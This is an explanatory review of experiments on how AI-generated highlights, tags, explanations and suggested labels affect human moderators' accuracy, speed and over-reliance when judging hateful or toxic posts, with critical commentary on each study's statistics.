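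To show that an annotation changed people's minds, a study has to find more reversals than would have happened without it. If 20% of moderators reverse their decision after seeing an explanation, the explanation may have had a strong effect, a weak one or none, depending on how many would have reversed it anyway.

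## Highlighting offensive words

Highlights are the easiest annotation to build, because a tool needs only a word list to colour the offensive words in a comment. To test whether highlights help, Carton and colleagues recruited 480 crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) in August 2018 and showed them comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The study covered toxic comments in general, including plain rudeness, so its results apply to hate speech only indirectly.

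### How the experiment worked

Participants predicted how many other people would call a comment toxic, rather than giving their own opinion. The researchers had already asked 54 other workers to rate each comment, and participants chose one of four ranges for the share who called it toxic: under 25%, 25–50%, 50–75% or over 75%. Every question therefore had a right answer, based on this poll rather than a platform's policy. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

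Each participant judged 48 comments for $1.25, plus five cents for every right answer. The researchers left out attention checks because they would have encouraged people to read every word, which could have hidden any time saved by the highlights.

The researchers balanced the sample using the dataset's older labels. According to those labels, the model chose the right range half the time, but according to the new ratings, it was right only 37.5% of the time. On an ordinary sample from the same dataset, it was right 86% of the time. In the instructions, the researchers warned participants that the model was "not entirely reliable".

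The study had six groups of 80 people. One group saw only the comment, one saw the comment with highlights, and one saw the comment and the model's predicted range. The other three groups saw the prediction with one of three kinds of highlight.

The "full" highlights came from the model itself, which consisted of two neural networks. The first picked out words, and the second predicted the comment's toxicity from those words alone. The researchers trained the two together to make accurate predictions from as few words as possible. They also penalised the first network if the words it left out still looked toxic, so that it would pick all the abuse and not just enough to support the prediction. When the model predicted low toxicity, it usually picked no words, and the comment appeared without highlights.

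For the "partial" highlights, the researchers kept only the passage that gave the most accurate prediction by itself. The "keyword" highlights came from a much simpler classifier that gives every word a fixed weight. It coloured the most toxic words wherever they appeared, so its highlights could conflict with the prediction beside them. The table shows invented examples of the three kinds of highlights on the comment about the Ruritanian neighbours. A real model from 2018 could easily have missed the insinuation about spoons.

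| Kind | What the participant might see |
|---|---|
| Full | Ruritanians have moved in next door, so **count your spoons**. **Sly lot.** |
| Partial | Ruritanians have moved in next door, so **count your spoons**. Sly lot. |
| Keyword | Ruritanians have moved in next door, so count your spoons. **Sly** lot. |

### Highlights made people guess too low

| What participants saw | Right range | Too low | Too high | Same range as model | Seconds per comment |
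|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| Full highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 43.6% | 9.8 |
| Prediction | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and full highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 53.3% | 10.0 |
| Prediction and partial highlights | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 51.9% | 10.7 |
| Prediction and keyword highlights | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 53.1% | 9.9 |

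The "too low" and "too high" figures must be shares of all answers, because in every row they and the accuracy add up to 100%, apart from rounding. So they aren't false-negative and false-positive rates in the usual sense, though the paper calls them that. They also don't show how many comments people would have removed. Someone who chooses 50–75% for a comment that 90% of raters called toxic has guessed too low, but might still remove it.

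Highlights alone led the average participant to guess too low on about 17 of 48 comments instead of 13, and too high on about 6 instead of 9. Both changes were statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Accuracy fell by three points, which could easily be chance. The researchers planned for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change, so they could have missed a real loss of two or three points.

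In signal detection terms, this looks like a higher threshold for judging a comment abusive, with no improvement in telling abusive comments from acceptable ones. A platform that removes too many acceptable comments might welcome the milder judgements, but it would also miss more abuse, and it could get much the same trade-off by telling moderators to remove less.

The model's prediction, by contrast, raised agreement with the model from 43.2% to 53.5%, whether or not the model was right. Participants were as likely to reject correct predictions as incorrect ones. They became more accurate where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong. Overall accuracy fell by two points, which could be chance.

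Adding highlights to the prediction left both agreement and accuracy almost unchanged. This was the most disappointing result, because the main reason to use highlights is the hope that seeing a model's evidence will help people notice when it is weak. Carton and colleagues suggest that people could already spot the potentially toxic words but found it harder to judge how others would take them, which highlighting does not help with. Written explanations can address this difficulty more directly, and *BiasX* (2023) reports that they helped people recognise subtly toxic posts.

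When participants also saw a prediction, full highlights cut the time they spent on each comment by about 16%. This only offset the delay from the prediction, which on its own slowed them by 1.7 seconds a comment, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own view. Participants were about as fast with both annotations as with neither.

### Why people missed more toxicity

Carton and colleagues think that participants concentrated on the coloured words and neglected the rest of the comment, which sometimes contained abuse too. Participants may also have assumed that the model had classified comments without any colour as harmless. About half of the comments had little or no highlighting, so this could have influenced many answers.

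The researchers' separate results for toxic and non-toxic predictions give some support to the second explanation. With highlights, participants agreed more often with non-toxic predictions and less often with toxic ones, and the two changes roughly cancelled out overall. The non-toxic predictions had no colour, so people did seem to take its absence as reassurance.

The lower agreement with toxic predictions is harder to explain by skimming. People who read only the coloured words would have seen the worst parts of the comment, so they should have agreed with the model more. Participants may have examined the marked words and found them milder than the prediction led them to expect. The researchers did not test this split for significance, so it is only suggestive.

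Other results from the experiment give at best weak support to the idea that people skim. If people skip unmarked text, they should have missed more with partial highlights than with full ones. They did guess too low slightly more often with partial highlights, but the difference could be due to chance. Skipping much of the text should also have saved time, but highlights alone saved only 0.4 seconds a comment, which could also be due to chance.

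Eye tracking could settle the matter, but few studies have used it to examine how highlights change reading, according to *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (2024). The paper describes an earlier experiment in which readers looked at both highlighted words and important words without highlights, rather than simply jumping from one highlight to the next.

#### Evidence from visual search

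Visual search experiments show more clearly what happens when a mark is in the wrong place. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, asked people to look for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background. A third of the pictures contained a T. One group saw no marks. The other two groups saw a red circle in every picture with a T, and it surrounded the T 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other.

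When the usually reliable circle surrounded the wrong letter, people found only 42% of the Ts, compared with 63% for the group without circles. People with reliable circles also gave up sooner when a picture had a circle but no T, after 3.3 seconds instead of 4.4. Unreliable circles did no such harm, and people who had them found 62% of the Ts that lay outside a circle. People seem to have learned how far to trust the circles.

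The reliable circles still helped overall, raising the share of Ts found from 63% to 78%. If moderators read comments in a similar way, a more accurate highlighter would leave less abuse unmarked, but moderators would be more likely to overlook any that remained unmarked.

In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), students with brief training searched breast X-rays, one in ten of which contained a tumour. Software appeared to put a red box on 60% of the tumours, put it in the wrong place for 20%, and show no box for the other 20%. Students missed the tumours with no box most often. This fits the idea that people take a missing box as a sign that the image has no tumour. However, the experiments had no condition in which the software was absent, so they can't show how many of those tumours the students would have missed anyway.

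A misplaced mark can also affect how people judge a target they have found. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump when the image had a wrong mark, though the same laboratory has not always found this effect. Similarly, highlighting a mild insult in a comment might make an accusation beside it seem less serious, even to someone who has read both.

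These findings probably apply best to long posts, where a moderator has to decide when to stop reading. Reading a comment differs from searching a picture, and a comment of a dozen words has little to search.

### Highlights after a first reading

Moderators could avoid some of these problems by reading the plain text first. Freitas dos Santos, Osman and Schorlemmer (2024) used this order in *Can Interpretability Layouts Influence Human Perception of Offensive Sentences?* They recruited 114 people online and gave each 20 sentences, ten to judge for misogyny and ten for racism. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the sentence belonged in that category, then rated it again after seeing it with information from a classifier.

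Each participant saw one of three layouts. The first coloured words in the sentence green if they raised the classifier's score and red if they lowered it. The second listed the words that counted most towards the category across the whole training set. The third combined the two.

The researchers calculated each word's contribution with a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a blank version of the sentence, $\bar{x}$, and moves in small steps to the real one, $x$. At each step, it measures how strongly the classifier's score $M$ responds to a small change in word $i$. The word's contribution is

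$$r_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M\big(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the distance travelled, from 0 for the blank to 1 for the full sentence. In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over perhaps 20 to 300 steps. Deleting a word and scoring the sentence again answers a similar question, but only compares two points.

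None of the layouts moved the average rating significantly. The estimated change was −0.22 points for the coloured words and −0.02 for each of the other two. The standard errors were about 0.6, so the study can't rule out a shift of a whole point in either direction. The researchers chose the group size of 38 to detect a large effect, of 0.84 standard deviations.

The analysis may also have made the estimates less precise. The reported degrees of freedom fit 40 different sentences better than 20 sentences that each appeared twice. If the statistical model treated the plain and annotated versions as unrelated, it lost most of the benefit of having people rate the same sentence twice.

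Individual ratings could also have changed in opposite directions and left the average the same. The study had no reference labels, so it can't show whether any changes made the ratings more accurate. Many of the sentences were also so explicit that highlights could add little, and one participant said the language made the answers "very obvious".

Some participants noticed mistakes in the highlights. One complained that the tool had not marked "big lipped" as racist. Because everyone had first read each sentence without highlights, the study provides little evidence about whether people overlook such phrases when the highlights are there from the start.

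Kunar compared the two orders. Students missed 29% of the tumours when the boxes appeared with the X-ray, and 21% when they searched and answered first, then saw the boxes and could change their answer. False alarms did not increase overall. Answering first helped when the box was in the wrong place, but students did slightly worse when it was in the right place, missing 11% of those tumours instead of 6%. The order made no significant difference for tumours without a box. Reading a post before seeing its highlights may therefore help moderators when highlights are misplaced, but not when they are missing.

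It also uses up the time that highlights are supposed to save. Letting people choose when to see the marks is a quicker compromise, but in another of Kunar's experiments students asked for them on only 34% of images. They missed more tumours than when the marks appeared automatically (32% against 26%) but raised fewer false alarms (17% against 30%).

### How much better highlights would help

The model that Carton and colleagues used was wrong so often that better highlights might have given better results. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks* by controlling the quality of the highlights. They asked 1,337 crowd workers simple questions about texts, such as whether a scientific abstract described a study of older adults or whether a product review was about a book. Other workers had supplied the highlights,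 which the researchers sorted into useful and useless. Some groups saw useful highlights on none, a third, two-thirds or all of the texts, and another group saw texts without highlights.

Accuracy didn't rise significantly even when every text had useful highlights. On the older-adults question, the median rose from 67% to 78%, but the difference across all the groups wasn't statistically reliable. Poor highlights did lower accuracy on the easy book question, where people working without highlights had a median of 94%. On one of the harder questions, F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.72 without highlights but no higher than 0.55 on texts with misleading ones. Part of that gap may arise because confusing texts tend to get misleading highlights.

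Good highlights saved much more time here than in the toxicity experiment. With useful highlights on every review, the median time for the book question fell from 15.6 to 9.5 seconds. In a follow-up with long abstracts, 83% of which had useful highlights, the median time fell from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds (44%), with no change in median accuracy. This supports the idea that highlights help more on long posts than on short ones.

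Workers who saw only useless highlights were about as fast as those who saw good ones, probably because they soon learned to ignore the highlights. Workers were slowest when most highlights were bad but some were good. Moderators may similarly do worse with a highlighter that is right just often enough to keep their attention than with one they have learned to ignore.

*HoT* (2025) tested highlights made by large language models. The models answered maths and reading questions and marked the key facts in both the question and the answer. Then 63 students judged whether each answer was right, with or without the highlights. Half of the answers were wrong. Highlights cut the students' average time from 62 to 47 seconds. They raised the students' accuracy from 79% to 84% when the model was right, but lowered it from 72% to 55% when the model was wrong.

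Highlighting raised scores by 5.7 points when the model was right and lowered them by 17.4 when it was wrong, so it helps overall only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. This threshold is rough because individual scores varied widely and the gain, unlike the loss, could be due to chance. The researchers estimate that highlights would still help on their full datasets, where the models are usually right, but a model's accuracy on a moderation queue could well be below 75%.

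The students' task also differed from moderation in that they were checking the model's reasoning, so the highlights served as evidence for its answer and made it more convincing. But in the toxicity experiment, highlights made people less likely to agree with the model that a comment was toxic. Highlights apparently don't always make people trust a model more, and the effect may depend on what people take them as evidence for.

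### What applies to current models

A current language model can take a whole conversation into account, so it would be much more likely than the 2018 model to mark "count your spoons" and should make fewer mistakes with quoted abuse. The 2018 model's error rate and choice of words are therefore no guide to those of today's models. The results on accuracy may still hold, because even the useful highlights in the study by Ramírez and colleagues, which people had chosen, mainly saved time rather than improving accuracy.

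Better models may still mark something in every text. One of the automatic highlighters that Ramírez and colleagues tested in 2019 looked for supporting passages even when a text contained none. A language model required to list the offensive words in a comment could make the same mistake when the comment is acceptable, unless it can also answer that there are none.

Word lists are a poor way to highlight hate speech. Carton and colleagues found no significant difference between full and keyword highlights, and concluded that even dictionary methods can work as well as sophisticated ones if they catch enough of the relevant text. Their comparison was weak, because about half of the comments had little or no colour in any version. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the automatic filter on the streaming site Twitch, shows how much hate a filter can miss when it relies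 on particular words. The researchers sent the filter over 107,000 messages. On some datasets, up to 94% of the hateful ones got through, but the filter removed all of them once the researchers added slurs. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or to empower. A highlighter with the same weakness could miss most of the hate and colour much of the acceptable speech.

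Most recent studies of highlights on hateful text have not measured the accuracy of people's decisions. *Explaining in context* (2026), an eye-tracking study of Arabic hate speech, found that highlights made explanations seem more informative. *User‐Based Evaluation of Explainability Techniques for Misogyny Detection in Code‐Mixed Hindi–English* (Yadav, Kaushik and McDaid, 2026) tested how well people could predict a classifier's behaviour from its explanations. In *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), five people rated explanations for 40 posts that paired right and wrong labels with right and wrong highlights. That design could also measure over-reliance if participants had to decide what to do with each post.

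In *Needling Through the Threads* (2025), which tested a tool for navigating long online discussions, eight of ten moderators valued the highlights, mainly for efficiency, though the study didn't time their work. Three said the highlights had helped them catch comments they might otherwise have missed. Unlike the highlights in the toxicity experiment, these directed moderators to comments within a long thread. Highlights could help moderators find comments to review and still be a poor guide to whether those comments break the rules.

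## Marking target groups, intent and implied stereotypes

Besides highlighting rude words, a tool can tag a comment's target and intent, or state a stereotype that the comment only implies. In the two main experiments on these annotations, naming the target group barely changed people's accuracy. Naming the intent or stating the stereotype changed it more, but in both experiments this may have been partly because the annotation gave away the answer.

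### Producing and testing the tags

In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model since surpassed, to tag the training posts in three public hate-speech datasets according to written guidelines. They then used those tags to train a much smaller model, RoBERTa-large, to tag new posts. The smaller model is cheaper to run on every comment, but it learns GPT-4o's mistakes and adds its own.

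The five intent tags were derogation, threat, hate crime (inciting a crime motivated by hate), comparison (a negative comparison between groups) and animosity. The target tags covered neutral mentions of a group as well as insulting names for it. In the comment about the Ruritanian neighbours, "Ruritanians" would get a neutral ethnicity tag, and "count your spoons" might get "derogation".

The posts for the human experiment came from the Implicit Hate Corpus, a set of tweets that includes both open and veiled hate. Five senior moderators picked posts independently, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed. They recruited 100 native English speakers through the crowd-work site Clickworker. The ethics statement describes the participants as professional moderators trained in handling hate speech, but the paper gives no details of their training, so it is safer to treat them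 as crowd workers.

Each participant judged about 63 posts as hateful or not. The study had seven settings: plain text, target tags, intent tags, a classifier's probability that the post was hateful, and a random control for each of the three annotations. The controls highlighted random words or showed a random number between 0 and 1.

### Intent tags raised accuracy

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Seconds per post | Usefulness (1–5) |
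|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.67 | 27.0 | – |
| Target tags | 0.68 | 34.1 | 3.46 |
| Random target tags | 0.64 | 39.5 | 2.54 |
| Intent tags | 0.79 | 33.3 | 3.81 |
| Random intent tags | 0.66 | 38.3 | 2.69 |
| Model probability | 0.71 | 31.8 | – |
| Random probability | 0.67 | 33.7 | – |

Carvallo and colleagues report that accuracy differed significantly across the seven settings, but they report no tests between pairs of settings. If the roughly 6,300 decisions were spread evenly, each setting had about 900, and chance alone could produce a difference of about four points between two settings. By this rough estimate, the 12-point gain from intent tags is much larger than chance would explain, the one-point gain from target tags could easily be chance, and the four-point gain from the model's probability is borderline.

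The paper leaves unclear whether each participant worked in only one setting. If so, each setting had about 14 people, and even a slight tendency for some people to be more accurate than others would double the margin to about eight points. There would still be a gain from intent tags, but its size would be very uncertain.

According to the paper's abstract, intent tags let moderators outperform the classifier by 12.9%. That figure is relative: the moderators scored 0.79 and the classifier 0.70, a lead of nine percentage points. For someone choosing a display, the 12-point gain over plain text is more relevant. The abstract also gives a 41% increase in perceived helpfulness "over the control group", which here means people shown random intent tags (3.81 against 2.69), because those who saw plain text had nothing to rate.

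Participants with annotations were more accurate than both the classifier and participants without annotations. This is notable because unaided participants were slightly less accurate than the classifier, and in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people who were less accurate than the AI usually did worse with its help than the AI did alone. Intent tags may help more because they give people something to check rather than an answer to accept, but the unusual result is also a reason to look closely at how the study chose its posts.

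The classifier's accuracy was 0.70 in every setting except target tags, where it was 0.64. If the classifier was the same throughout, the posts with target tags were probably harder, so the tags may have had a modest benefit that the table doesn't show.

The paper gives two different times for target tags, 30 seconds in the text and 34.12 in the table. Target tags were faster than intent tags by the first figure and slower by the second, but slower than plain text by both. Part of the delay may come from the study itself, because participants who saw tags also had to rate how useful they were, and the paper doesn't say whether the recorded time includes this.

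If the times are taken at face value, a person could judge 133 plain posts an hour and get 89 right and 44 wrong. With intent tags, the same person would judge 108 posts and get 85 right and 23 wrong. The tags would therefore nearly halve mistakes per hour without increasing correct decisions. A platform with a fixed queue would need about a quarter more moderator time with the tags.

### How an intent tag can give away the verdict

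An intent tag such as "threat" comes close to marking a post as hateful. The appendix lists all five intents under the heading "Hate Speech Intent", and each one is a hostile act. The target tags include neutral mentions, but there is no intent tag for a harmless purpose, such as joking or reporting someone else's words. A tagger that followed these definitions well would put intent tags mainly on hateful posts, so participants could have scored well by removing every post with one. Carvallo and colleagues don't report how many acceptable posts carried an intent tag.

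The comparison with random tags doesn't show whether the intents themselves helped. Real intent tags marked relevant words and probably appeared more often on hateful posts than on acceptable ones. Random tags did neither, so either difference could explain why accuracy was 13 points higher with real intent tags. A better control would put a plain "flagged" label on exactly the posts that had intent tags. If people were just as accurate with that label, the intents themselves would have added nothing to accuracy.

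The classifier's results give evidence on both sides. When the researchers trained it on the Implicit Hate Corpus and tested it on another dataset, its F1 score was 0.57 both without tags and with target tags, but 0.83 with intent tags. A gain this large suggests that the intent tags conveyed much of GPT-4o's judgement about which posts were hateful. On the posts in the moderation study, however, the classifier trained on text with intent tags was right only 70% of the time. It should have done better if the tags had been a near-perfect sign of hate there. Participants were right 79% of the time, so they probably weren't just removing every tagged post.

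The choice of posts may also have favoured the tags. The senior moderators chose posts from an already tagged version of the corpus. If they could see the tags, they may have agreed with each other partly because of them, or passed over posts that were poorly tagged. Requiring four of the five to agree would also have removed many of the contested posts on which moderators most need help.

The paper doesn't report recall or the false-positive rate, so intent tags may have made people better at recognising hate or just more willing to remove posts. It also doesn't report the share of posts that were hateful, which matters a great deal if people treat the tag as a verdict.

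Suppose a tagger puts an intent tag on 80% of hateful posts and 10% of acceptable ones. In a test set that is half hateful, 89% of the tagged posts are hateful, and a moderator who removed every tagged post and kept the rest, without reading any of them, would be 85% accurate. In a queue where one post in 22 is hateful, only 28% of the tagged posts are hateful, so most of the posts that moderator removed would be acceptable.

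Developers can build this problem into a tagger through its training data. *Latent Hatred* (2021) introduced the Implicit Hate Corpus, for which labellers first sorted tweets into explicit hate, implicit hate and not hate. They then named the target and implied statement of the implicit-hate tweets. A tagger trained only on those second-stage labels would have no acceptable posts in its training data, and might find a stereotype in any post. Carvallo and colleagues used GPT-4o's tags instead, so their tagger does not necessarily have this flaw. A platform can check its own tagger by counting how often it tags posts that moderators have judged acceptable.

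### What random marks reveal about bad ones

Random tags reduced accuracy surprisingly little. Accuracy was one point lower with random intent tags than with plain text, and three points lower with random target tags, and either difference could be due to chance. The random tags mainly slowed participants down, by 11 or 12 seconds per post compared with plain text and about 5 seconds compared with the real tags. Participants also rated the random tags as much less useful than the real ones, so they evidently noticed the problem.

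This differs from the experiment by Ramírez and colleagues, in which workers who saw only useless highlights soon learned to ignore them and worked quickly. In the tagging study, participants had to rate the highlights, which probably made the highlights harder to ignore. Participants may also have spent time trying to work out why a tool would mark those words.

A test with random words can't establish that wrong tags are mostly harmless, because a random word is usually irrelevant rather than misleading. In the experiment by Ramírez and colleagues, misleading highlights went with much lower F1 scores on one question. Irrelevant highlights made little difference on the same question, with F1 between 0.68 and 0.70, compared with 0.72 without highlights.

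A real tagger's mistakes are more likely to be misleading than irrelevant. It might mark a quoted threat as a threat, or a joke among friends as derogation. Random tags therefore probably understate the harm a faulty tagger would do. The plausible false tags in the study by Calabrese and colleagues are a fairer test.

Accuracy was 0.67 with random probabilities, the same as with plain text. If participants had classified a quarter of the posts by the random number alone, their accuracy would have fallen to about 0.63, roughly the smallest drop the study could have detected. Participants may therefore have anchored on the numbers somewhat, but they can't have followed them most of the time.

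Participants also gave real and random probabilities almost the same rating, 3.08 and 3.12 out of 5. Carvallo and colleagues take this as a sign that people couldn't tell meaningful probabilities from meaningless ones. This is weak evidence, because the paper defines the rating as how certain the model seemed rather than how useful the number was, and a random 0.95 looks just as certain as a real one.

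### Stating the implied stereotype

*BiasX* tested full sentences as well as target tags. The researchers recruited 454 crowd workers in the United States, trained them in four practice rounds, and asked each to judge the same 30 social media posts. Participants could allow the post, let users hide it, show it behind a warning, or block it. The first two options were for posts without prejudice, and random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

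Ten of the posts were easy. Ten were subtly toxic, such as a request for "one of the boys" to carry something because it was too heavy for the woman addressed. The other ten looked toxic but were acceptable, and many of them were just full of swearing. The researchers chose the 20 hard posts from those a toxicity classifier had got wrong, keeping only the ones whose correct answer they considered unambiguous.

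One group of participants saw only the post. A second also saw which group GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, had named as the post's target. A third saw GPT-3.5's target and a sentence about what the post implied, and the fourth saw a target and sentence that the researchers had written. Acceptable posts had annotations too, such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate", with "N/A" as the target. Participants therefore couldn't judge a post by whether it had an annotation, although "N/A" was a strong hint.

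| What participants saw | Subtly toxic | Acceptable but looks toxic | Easy | All posts | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% | 10.6 |
| Target only | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 61.7% | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 explanation | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% | 15.0 |
| Expert explanation | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% | 14.9 |

Expert explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 points on the acceptable posts that looked toxic, so people must have become better at telling the two kinds apart, rather than just stricter. GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy by 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts and lowered it by 2.1 points on the acceptable ones. People may have become slightly more inclined to remove posts, but the changes could also be chance, since each group had only about 113 people judging ten posts of each kind.

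The researchers also scored the answers more simply, counting the two stricter options as "toxic" and the other two as "not toxic". On the hard posts, people with GPT-3.5's explanations had a recall of 56.4% and a false-positive rate of 22.3%. With expert explanations, the figures were 64.1% and 19.9%. Sensitivity ($d'$) was about 0.92 with GPT-3.5's explanations and 1.21 with the experts', while the threshold for calling a post toxic was nearly the same.

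The expert explanations show what a tool could achieve if it were never wrong. Members of the same research team chose the posts, confirmed the reference labels and wrote the explanations, so the text always supported the expected answer. Even so, participants judged 36% of the subtly toxic posts acceptable after reading a correct explanation of why they weren't, which is a high rate of under-reliance. Some of these participants may have understood the implied stereotype but disagreed that it was toxic. More liberal participants scored higher than more conservative ones, which suggests that at least some of the errors were disagreements about the rules.

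GPT-3.5 alone would have been more accurate than the people who read its explanations. On the simpler scoring, its explanations pointed to the right answer for 25 of the 30 posts, or 83%. People who read them were right 77% of the time, and those who read expert explanations were right 80% of the time. Thirty hand-picked posts are too few to rank people and models in general, but here too, an improvement over unaided people would not have been enough to justify showing the explanations.

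#### The cost of naming only the target

Target tags added 4 seconds to a median time of 10.6 seconds. Reading one or two words takes far less than 4 seconds, so participants were presumably thinking about why the tool had named the group. They took no longer with full explanations than with the tag alone, perhaps because the explanations included the reason.

The extra thinking didn't improve accuracy, which was 61.7% on all posts, compared with 61.8% without any annotation. On the easy posts, accuracy fell by almost four points. In a survey afterwards, 56% of the people who had seen only targets agreed that the task was mentally demanding, compared with 41% in each of the two groups with explanations. The researchers conclude that naming only the group could mislead moderators.

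#### When the explanation is wrong

One of the subtly toxic posts was a joke that in Alabama, the dating site eHarmony and the family-history site Ancestry are the same website, implying that people there marry their relatives. GPT-3.5's explanation left this out, gave the target as "N/A", and described the post as a joke about two unrelated websites. Of the people who read this explanation, 39.8% answered correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw the post alone and 60% of those who read the expert explanation.

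Many of the people misled by GPT-3.5's explanation would have understood the joke without it, but the explanation gave them an innocent reading that was easy to accept. Showing only the target tag did much less harm, and 52.7% of the people in that group answered correctly. People given an explanation with only one reading can evidently be persuaded that there are no others.

A correct explanation can have an equally large effect in the other direction. Another post insisted that a person was "still a man" under the make-up, without mentioning transgender people. From the text alone, 39.7% of participants judged it correctly, compared with 60.2% who saw GPT-3.5's explanation and 58.1% who saw the experts'. The researchers chose these two posts as illustrations, so neither shows the typical size of the effect.

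People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their quality. About 77% of those who read GPT-3.5's text said it had made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, as did 78% of those who read the experts' text, even though GPT-3.5 was wrong about four of the ten subtly toxic posts. In the tagging study, people gave random tags low ratings, so they can apparently recognize nonsense but miss mistakes in fluent text.

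GPT-3.5's error rate is out of date. The researchers report that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was right on eight of the ten subtly toxic posts, compared with six for GPT-3.5. Current models should do better, so their explanations might help nearly as much as the experts' did. But each remaining mistake could do just as much harm, and a current model would probably make it sound more convincing.

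### Why naming the group helps less

Moderators can usually see which group a comment is about, unless the tool hides it, as it does for some moderators in *HateBuffer* (2025). The tag "Ruritanians: nationality" therefore usually repeats information already in the comment. It would also be correct for "Ruritanians have moved in next door and brought us a cake", so it does little to separate hateful comments from acceptable ones. The tag "Alleges dishonesty" would be wrong for the comment about the cake, and it identifies the part of the original comment that breaks the rule.

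If this reasoning is right, target tags should help more when a comment doesn't state its target. The post about the transgender person fits that prediction. Naming only the target raised the share of correct answers from 39.7% to 54.5%, which was most of the gain from the full explanation. One post is not enough to establish the rule, but a platform could easily test it by showing target tags only on comments that don't name a group.

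People also seem to judge plain abuse much the same way whichever protected group it attacks. In *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post calling its targets "filthy animals" who should be punished. Only the reason for the attack varied: ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation. Support for removing the post or suspending the account was 74.2% for ethnicity, 69.2% for gender and 71.9% for sexual orientation. The spread was wider in the United States, from about 48% for gender to about 60% for ethnicity. The participants were members of the public giving their own preferences. The post was also extreme, so the target could matter more for milder comments.

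A group label can change people's judgement when it adds information that isn't in the text. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which crowd workers rated tweets, some of them in African American English, a dialect whose ordinary expressions outsiders often take for abuse. Some workers saw a tool's guess at the dialect and were told to treat it as a clue to the author's race. The share who said that a tweet in the dialect could offend someone was 42.5% without this information and 33.1% with it. The label described the author rather than the target, and it might have had a smaller effect without the instructions. The study also had no reference labels to check the new ratings against, so it is hard to say how many of the changes were corrections.

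Drawing attention to a group could also let a moderator's feelings about it influence the decision. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) compared people's hate-speech labels with their scores on a test of implicit bias. People with more bias concerning a group applied the hate-speech label to more of the items that mentioned it. They saw no tags, so the finding doesn't show that a target tag would strengthen this tendency, but it is a reason to check removals separately for each group after introducing such tags.

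Two experiments with different posts, participants and tagging models found that target tags had little effect, though neither rules out a gain of a few points. The evidence that naming what is done to the group helps is weaker. Only one study favours intent tags, and the tags in it may have revealed the verdict. Stated stereotypes clearly helped only when people who knew the right answer had written them.

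Neither experiment isolated cases where the decision depends on the target, as when one comment calls a finance minister a "sly man" and another calls Ruritanians a "sly lot". The two comments would get nearly identical intent tags, and only the target tag would clearly differ. Only a test with such matched pairs would show whether moderators use that difference.

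## Showing the model's verdict and its written reasons

A moderator who sees only tags still has to decide whether a comment is hateful. A model's verdict provides an answer to that question, and a written explanation adds reasons for it. In the toxicity experiment by Carton and colleagues, showing participants the model's prediction raised their agreement with the model by about ten points, whether or not the prediction was right. Larger studies of suggested labels have since measured this effect in more detail, though on subjects other than hate speech.

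### How far suggestions move people's labels

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowd workers to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. In the main set of 200 excerpts, New Yorkers talked about Covid-19 and vaccines. Workers ticked whichever of 20 themes applied, such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme usually counted if at least three of them chose it.

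One group worked without suggestions. A second saw a list headed "Suggested tags", a third saw the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", and a fourth found the suggested themes already highlighted on the form. These suggestions came from GPT-4. Another group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1, which Meta lets others download and run. The table shows how many of a model's suggested themes people also chose. The unaided column compares people's choices with GPT-4's suggestions.

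| Labellers who had to agree | No suggestions | GPT-4 suggestions | Llama suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about the city from the labels. A majority of annotators found people basing their health decisions on data in only four excerpts when working without help, but in 19 when they saw GPT-4's list.

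The study had no expert labels, so it can't show whether people moved towards better or worse answers. Some of the movement was probably useful, because people considering 20 themes can overlook one and agree with it once reminded. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, describes a similar case, in which a language model flagged an Italian remark about vegetarian food that the human labellers had missed. A moderator choosing between "hateful" and "acceptable" has fewer options to overlook, so a suggestion could influence them less.

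Telling people that the tags came from an AI made little difference to how closely they followed the suggestions. Across the three GPT-4 displays, the overlap at the three-person threshold varied by only six points. That fits anchoring better than automation bias, although some people who weren't told the source may have guessed it.

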